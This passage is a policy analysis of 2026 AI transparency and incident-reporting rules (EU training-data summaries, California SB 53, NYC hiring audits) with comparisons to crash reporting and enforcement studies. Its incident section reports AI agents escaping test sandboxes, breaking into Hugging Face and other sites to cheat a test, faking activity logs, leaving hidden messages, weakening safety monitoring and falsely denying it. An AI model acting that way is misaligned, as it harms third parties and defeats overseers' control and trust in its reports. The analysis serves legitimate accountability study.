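*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a more systematic search in January 2026, using search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. The search started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from them. It did find summaries from four other developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Bria AI. It also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but did not mention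 the law.

Two months later, on 24 March 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* still counted only four providers that had completed the form, all with small or open-source models. That month *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that well-funded labs should be able to complete it too.

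The four early filers faced no more risk of a fine than OpenAI did, but they also had much less to lose by publishing a summary, so their filings don't prove that some companies obey a rule because it is a rule. Bria trained its model only on licensed images, and the Swiss AI Initiative used public datasets and no crawler of its own. Such developers present themselves as open, so a full summary is more likely to help their reputation than hurt it. Their example is weak evidence that small developers in California or New York, who also face no fine, will report an incident that makes them look bad.

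### The rush before August 2026

The dates on individual summaries are more informative than the totals. The dates in the table come from the developers' own forms where possible: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The rest come from the website of the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The site has a page for each model, including *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), *Gemma 4* (2026), *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.5*.

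| Model | Developer | Release | Date on the summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | Over 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | None found | – |
| Ministral 3 3B | Mistral | 2 December 2025 | 31 July 2026 | 241 days |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 2 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 120 days |
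| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 (second version) | 91 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 days |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 6 days early |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 23 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1 day |

These nine models are not a random sample, but the pattern is fairly clear. Where developers released a model between November and April and later published a summary, the summary has a date in July. For models they released in July, they had a summary ready within two weeks. Two of the summaries are dated 31 July, which was a Friday, and the power to fine began that Sunday. (The form itself, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has the year as 2025, four months before the model came out. This is presumably a typing error.)

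The dates record each summary's last update, not its first publication, which is a serious weakness. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), on 9 July researchers graded a copy of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had last updated on 26 June. Yet OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and still labelled version 1. So some of the dates from late July may belong to revisions, and the true delays may be shorter than the gaps in the table. They are unlikely to be much shorter for the models from 2025, because researchers looked for these companies' summaries in December, January and March and found none.

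The number of published training-data summaries also rose quickly. Shortly before the fines began, Maynard, who keeps a public dataset of them, counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The providers included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing as of 7 August. The lab's undated page *Discovered Public Summaries* lists 44. Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries found and 46 thought to be missing.

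### Whether the fines made the difference

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Maynard thinks this grace period accounts for most of the early absences. It explains why some older models have no summary, but not why the summaries marked late in the table were late. When the template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones so that the grace period would cover them. Google and OpenAI have largely ruled out that excuse for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, since their own forms describe both as new models rather than modifications of earlier ones.

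The companies may have needed time to learn the template. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements. Nine days was short notice, and a company fighting copyright lawsuits will want its lawyers to read every line, which could justify a delay of a month or two. It is harder to believe that OpenAI needed until the summer to write its fairly general answers, when a Polish volunteer project had completed the same form by January.

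The rising totals are poor evidence either way because they count models, so a developer that releases a model every month adds to the total without behaving any better. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, and some cover models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which it released in 2023 and need not document until 2027. Counting developers avoids this problem. There were four in January, 20 on the list of 44 summaries, and 28 on the latest list.

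Researchers have also searched harder. No official register of summaries exists, so they are hard to find. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard describes a second search on 23 July that found six summaries missing from the dataset, including ones from Adobe and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. The researchers in Dublin found several only after following a chain of links. Some of the growth since August must therefore come from better searching rather than new publication. But poor searching does not explain the leading developers' silence in the first seven months, because two separate groups had looked for those companies by name.

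The grace period, the template and wider searching can explain some of the record, but not why so many overdue summaries are dated in the same month. Something about August 2026 mattered, though perhaps not the fine itself. A legal department with a long list of new rules may schedule each task by the date on which a regulator can first act, much as people file tax returns in the last week without considering tax evasion. Open Future suggests another possibility, that the companies were waiting for a competitor to publish first. Once one large company had published, the others could see how little detail it had given. Both explanations depend on the enforcement date, but neither requires anyone to have calculated an expected fine.

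The latest list has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and several other recent Anthropic models, but the researchers could find none for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released all six after the duty began, so the Commission can presumably fine it for those too. Fear of fines alone should have led Anthropic to go back and fill the gaps. The company seems instead to have added the form to its checklist for new releases and left the backlog alone. OpenAI did go back and publish a summary for GPT-5.2, but for the GPT-5.6 family it published one for Luna and apparently none for Sol.

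The share of models with a summary does not seem to have risen since the fines began. On 7 August the researchers had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models on their two lists, or 66%. The latest figures are 80 of 126, or 63%, even though the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The comparison is rough because the researchers have been finding more missing summaries as well as more published ones, and because some of the 80 summaries were not yet due.

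A summary may already cover some of the 46 models counted as having none. Google's form for Gemini 3 Pro covers a family of models and names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a member, but the researchers appear to list that model among those without a summary. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, so the count could change considerably depending on whether the law allows a single form to cover a family.

Chinese developers published summaries later than American ones. By 7 August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The latest list adds Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but not Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Maynard points out that Moonshot has to publish a summary only if it has put those models on the EU market.

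### Summaries with little in them

A developer can fail in this duty by publishing no summary, publishing one late, or publishing one with very little detail. The researchers could find no summary for models from IBM, Writer, ServiceNow and the Italian company Almawave. Google, OpenAI and Mistral published late. Lack of detail is the hardest failure to measure, because somebody has to judge how much is enough.

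Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system that breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address and whether that address reaches the right person. Each answer earns one point, half a point or nothing, multiplied by a weight. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the weights between 1 and 25, depending on how important the researchers think the information is. One person scores each summary and a second checks the result. The answers produce two overall percentages. *Transparency* measures whether the developer has given the required information clearly and completely, and *usefulness* measures whether somebody such as a copyright holder could find and act on it. A score of 95% earns an A+, 60% a C+, 50% a C and 40% a D+.

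On the latest list, 15 of the 64 graded summaries have a B or better for transparency. Those 15 come mostly from European and open-source developers, along with Nvidia. None come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have a D+ for usefulness.

On its form for GPT-5.2, OpenAI answered the question about the most relevant domain names by listing kinds of site, such as academic repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, an enormous free archive of the web. Google's answer for Gemini 3 Pro refers to public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors, and it names no datasets under "List of large publicly available datasets". By Maynard's count, Google answered only three of the six questions about types of source and left the others blank.

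Microsoft's early document for Phi-4 was worse, scoring 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. In response to the template's question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

In August, the researchers had yet to see any developer name the specific websites it crawled. The owner of a small forum who suspects that Anthropic copied its users' comments to train Claude, as Reddit alleged in a 2025 lawsuit, would learn nothing about it from Anthropic's summaries.

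A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law. The scoring system counts optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who go further, and the researchers set the weights by their own judgement. GPT-5.5 lost marks for a slightly incorrect date format and for giving a general business address, which few people would call a serious breach. The system also favours developers with little to disclose, such as Bria, which uses licensed images and could skip most of the difficult questions. AI Accountability Lab describes low-quality summaries only as "potentially in breach" and as likely not to meet the legal duty.

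The template is also part of the problem. Its top size band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 fall into this band, as does SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. Even accurate answers would not let a reader tell these models' datasets apart by size. But the form has a field for domain names, so the template does not excuse the answers there.

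The researchers believe that most developers are trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Under the reporting model, this would be attractive because a missing summary is obvious, but to fine a company for a vague one, the Commission has to argue about what counts as "sufficiently detailed". A vague summary therefore removes most of the risk of a fine while revealing almost nothing that could help a plaintiff. If developers reason this way, the power to fine was quite effective at getting them to publish documents, but much less so at making those documents informative. The same reasoning could apply to incident reports, since sending a few bland sentences on time may be safer for a company than either not reporting or reporting candidly.

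### Notification and registration

Outsiders cannot study notifications of models with systemic risk in the same way, because developers send them to the Commission rather than publishing them. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but even a complete list would not show whether a developer had notified the Commission within two weeks, or at all, because the Commission can also designate models itself.

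The AI Office appears to know of some of these developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions in August about their additional duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. The Office could have learned of these models from formal notifications, informal meetings or the news.

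Developers have not yet had to register under New York's RAISE Act, because the duty starts on 1 January 2027. After that, the state's published list of registrants should make compliance far easier to check than it is for the EU's training summaries, which have no register.

### California's training-data law and the first complaint under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, similar to the EU's training summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels on food. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, although state lawyers might be able to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted statements, but these are too general to be of much use to somebody looking for a particular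 book or website.

xAI took the more open course of suing the state. A few days before the law took effect, it argued in federal court that the required disclosures would destroy its trade secrets and compel it to speak. A judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. A company that challenges a rule in court is not treating it as beneath notice, and a philosopher such as Duff might think better of it than of a competitor that quietly posts an empty page.

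In July, xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5 before the model went on sale there, although it had not signed the transparency part of the Code of Practice. It answered yes to all six questions about types of source. This is consistent with its lawsuit, because those answers reveal very few secrets. It suggests that even a company with strong objections to disclosure will fill in a form if the fine is large enough and the answers can be sufficiently vague.

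In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than of failing to produce a document. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required particular safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

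If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI filed its framework on time and then did not do what it had promised in it. Most people would probably judge that more harshly than a missed filing. Outsiders could make this complaint only because the framework was public, and they could not have made it about a confidential incident report.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a longer record, but it binds employers rather than AI developers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

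Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The share with an audit was under 5%, lower than the 9% of Californian data brokers that posted everything they should have. But nobody can tell how many of the other 373 broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. From outside, an employer that uses no such tool looks the same as one that has persuaded itself that its tool doesn't count, or one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a poor audit also has good reason to read the law narrowly, since a rejected applicant could use the results in a lawsuit.

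In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed the public web pages of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies' pages and found at least 17 potential cases.

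## What AI developers have disclosed about incidents

Anyone can check online whether an employer has posted a bias audit, but incident reports are harder to check because California keeps them confidential. Still, several serious AI incidents became public in 2026, and for most of them we know who disclosed the incident first, how long disclosure took, and whether an AI law required it.

### The Hugging Face breach

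Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose model had powered the agent.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, they had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

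Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts in other states allege that OpenAI identified its own models only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed the unusual activity but did not immediately connect it to Hugging Face.

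At a hearing of two California State Assembly committees on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal for SB 53 (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, did not say yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He had already told the committees that the recent incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure.

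Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, which is a separate question from whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. If Snow is right, OpenAI complied with the reporting section without sending a report. An empty portal could mean either that all developers have complied or that they have hidden every reportable incident.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

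Snow did not explain how he reached his conclusion. Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion of damage. Neither mentioned the deception category, which requires no injury or damage.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) rule out three of the four incident categories because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring, whether the test was designed to provoke this, and whether the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

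The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, though Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, point out that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. At that time, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This evidence makes deception easier to show, since faking logs directly subverts monitoring.

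Reporters and lawyers read the exclusion for evaluations differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes it to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because "this behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer.

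The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, has a broader exclusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports when a model hides its actions from monitoring, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger, but the reporting duty would probably not have covered it.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with no injuries and little financial damage falls far short of one that hurts more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. More capable models can nearly always do more harm, so greater capability alone can't satisfy this element. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved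 both, and OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

A court could reasonably decide either way. The duty arguably never arose, but Snow's answer was more confident than the text justifies, and he gave it before METR reported the faked logs.

Strict liability would not have made any difference here, because prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI had to file a report.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition depends on whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk, which a developer often can't tell until it has investigated. The point of a report is to give officials information they do not yet have. Even a required report would contain little more than a date and a short summary. Bauer-Kahan similarly said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

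Other laws may still apply to the breach itself. The fifteen attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. But the closest disclosure rule, California's data breach law, puts the duty to disclose on the company that was hacked.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. These cases fit the deception category much less well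 than OpenAI's does, because Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Meta's incident became public about a week later. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company during a test, and Meta then confirmed it, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Osmonbekov dates this to 6 August, but a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Irregular, the company running Meta's test, had also run Anthropic's, and called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", Shepparton News reported. Meta may therefore have found out about the breach only when Irregular began to investigate Anthropic's cases.

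On 4 September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

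On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on news reports and OpenAI's own account, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

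| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it first | Delay | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | Days | Arguably not |
| Anthropic's three cases | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | About three months from the earliest; six days after finding them | Very probably not |
| Meta | Not public | The Information, about 6 August | Unknown | Probably not |
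| German website | Spring | Reuters, 4 September | Months; some weeks after OpenAI found out | No, according to Mission Local, though the deception category is arguable |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, which told the public on 24 September | 84 days; about four weeks after OpenAI found it | Probably not |

New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. The EU's duty to report serious incidents was in force, but it is unclear whether any of these events caused harm serious enough to trigger it. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), says the EU is investigating the German and Hugging Face incidents.

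The German website incident is the most likely case of non-compliance. If the agents involved were deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, and if this showed enough catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it to California. OpenAI said nothing publicly for longer than that, but it could have sent the state a confidential report without outsiders knowing.

In the Medicare case, even an on-time SB 53 report would not have helped Australia much. The ordinary report goes to an office in California, and the reporting section does not require a developer to tell the victim. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. A law that names an office and a deadline can prevent some of this confusion, and New York's law will do so for its own officials.

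Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, OpenAI added two more on 20 October, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, which comes very close to the deception category. Nobody was hurt, so California's duty would again depend mainly on whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

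### Why the developers disclosed

The most favourable explanation is that developers disclose serious events because they think they should. Anthropic's case is the best evidence for this. It told the victims within three days of finding the incidents, although two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion (Anthropic had not yet reached the third), no journalist is known to have been investigating, and no AI law seems to have required a report.

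But Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, when customers and regulators were bound to ask whether its models had done the same. Irregular's staff also had to know, which made the incidents harder to keep secret. Admitting them a week after a competitor had admitted something worse was probably much less damaging than being first.

Pressure from victims or the press explains more of the other cases. Hugging Face had published its account and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything, so OpenAI could expect investigators to trace the agent. Meta and OpenAI confirmed the Muse Spark and German incidents after journalists had reported them. In the reporting model, the detection rate was already 1, so staying silent no longer had any advantage.

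The German case counts most heavily against the favourable explanation, because OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks and had time to disclose it first. The Medicare case is mixed, because OpenAI contacted the victim before any press report but about four weeks after finding the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is a reasonable motive for waiting a few days, but a short warning would have let the agency check its own systems in the meantime.

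We can't use these incidents to estimate how often developers disclose, since we only know about them because somebody disclosed them. KQED makes this point about companies that have announced nothing, and their silence is not good evidence that their models were free of incidents. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found traces of unauthorised activity on further websites, apparently by OpenAI's agents. The group's searches could only find agents that had left traces on the public internet.

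Disclosure also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Thirteen days after it identified its models, the fifteen attorneys general told it to preserve its records and to stop running such tests until it could show that they were safe. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and would cause problems with customers. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Other developers could easily have concluded the same from OpenAI's experience.

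The public reaction suggests that people can find silence about an incident seriously wrong even without a reporting statute. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and his criticism did not depend on a missed statutory deadline. This fits the philosophers' view that a duty to warn exists before any statute. It also suggests that the reputational loss *R* depends more on the danger and the delay than on whether the company broke a reporting law.

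### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

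This definition would be much easier to apply than the deception category. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's cases, and probably the Medicare one, since the agent reached non-public files. It might not cover the German website if the agents only posted messages there. It would leave out a model that deceives its developer without accessing anyone else's systems.

The monitoring duty matters as much as the definition. California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach about two months after it happened. A developer that must monitor its tests is less able to avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

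Some people suspect that OpenAI is asking for rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology needed to comply could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had told Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs.

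The effect on competition would probably be small under the current thresholds, because SB 53 covers few companies and penalises only the large ones. The suspicion would become more serious if California lowered the compute threshold. Anthropic's witness suggested considering this at the August hearing, because one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model. The timing also gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's motives, though a company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and it made this request a month after an embarrassing breach.

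California does not appear to have adopted the change so far. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still calling for broader safeguards after questioning AI executives in October. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

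### Crash reports for automated driving

The United States has a longer record of mandatory incident reporting for driving automation. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them and send an update after ten days. The maximum penalty was $22,992 a day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

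Most of the triggers are facts a bystander could confirm, such as whether someone went to hospital or an airbag inflated. The company must also know whether the system was on shortly before the crash, which it can often read from the vehicle's data. It does not have to decide whether the software deceived anyone or increased the risk of a catastrophe.

In roughly the first ten months of reporting, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla. NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send data back to the company automatically, so it learns of crashes that another manufacturer might never hear about. Similarly, an AI developer that seldom reads its logs would look safer than its competitors because it would find fewer incidents to report.

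A company can file incident reports on time and still conceal important facts, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise filed reports one day and ten days after the crash, and both left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than 100 employees had known about it before the company met regulators the day after the crash.

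NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024. Cruise also paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small amount for a subsidiary on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its California permits was far worse for Cruise. The state suspended them three weeks after the crash, partly because officials thought Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

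The criminal case against Cruise was about a false report. Deceiving an investigator would be wrong under almost any reporting rule, so Cruise's conduct was much closer to malum in se (wrong in itself) than a missed deadline would have been. A company might send an equally incomplete report about an AI model, and officials would find the omissions harder to detect without the witnesses and video that a crash often leaves.

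NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer required them to report a driver-assistance crash only because the vehicle was towed. That August, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, which would have been late even under the new deadline. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA noticed the delays from the dates in Tesla's own reports. As with medical devices, regulators cannot use the reports they receive to find incidents that were never reported.

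## Studies of inspection, fines and leniency

Once officials know that a company has missed a filing, they can fine it, talk to it, or treat it leniently if it admitted the lapse. Researchers have studied each response in other fields, and the results depend a good deal on what people expected before the regulator acted.

### Fines against paper mills

The most useful evidence on how a fine affects other companies comes from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to measure the pollution in its waste water and report it every month. The mills broke the limits for two common pollutants 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, so a mill that reported its own violation was usually not fined.

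When a regulator fined a mill, the chance of a violation across the state fell by about 64% over the next year and was still about 27% lower in the second. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others. Shimshack and Ward infer that managers saw other mills fined and concluded that the regulator was more willing to fine than they had thought. In the reporting model, this is a rise in *q*, the chance of a penalty after discovery. The detection rate *d* was already high because the mills reported on themselves.

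The size of the fine mattered much less, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1%. An extra inspection helped a little, but the effect faded after a year. Extra visits may have done so little partly because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand and could not choose mills purely at random. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, but there were only 44 of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

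The result probably owes little to any tendency to fine mills after an unusually bad spell, when violations would have fallen anyway. The economists found that a bad month barely predicted the same mill's violations four months later, and fines came on average more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that some regulators became stricter in several ways at once, so that the estimated effect of fines includes the effects of the other changes.

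The mills' reports also seem to have been fairly honest. Employees who falsified them risked prison, and mills did not report noticeably more violations in months when an inspector visited. AI regulators cannot assume that incident reports will be as honest, because they depend on far more judgement. Shimshack and Ward left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, so their study provides no direct evidence about filing duties.

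Still, the effect on neighbouring mills should carry over quite well to AI duties whose breach is easy to see, such as registration in New York. The few large frontier developers would all hear about the first fine within a day. The result also fits the record of clinical trials, where the FDA has relied on letters and many results are still missing. For incident reports, a fine would show developers the consequences of getting caught, but it would not make the next concealed incident easier to find.

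### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000) found that fining parents for picking up their children late from day care made them late more often. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with any child not picked up by closing time. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks, and then six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. Babysitters at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

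| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Low detection can't explain this, because parents knew that the staff would notice. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations is that the fine changed what parents believed about the consequences of being late. The contract did not state what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Parents inferred from the fine that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they did not forget this when the centres cancelled the fine. Another possibility is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but felt entitled to do so once they were paying.

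The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whom *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes, objected that nobody had checked the records kept by the study's research assistants and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown, who looks for errors in published research, found it suspicious that the number of children at each centre apparently stayed the same for 20 weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which might be the number enrolled. These are doubts about record-keeping, and nobody has shown misconduct.

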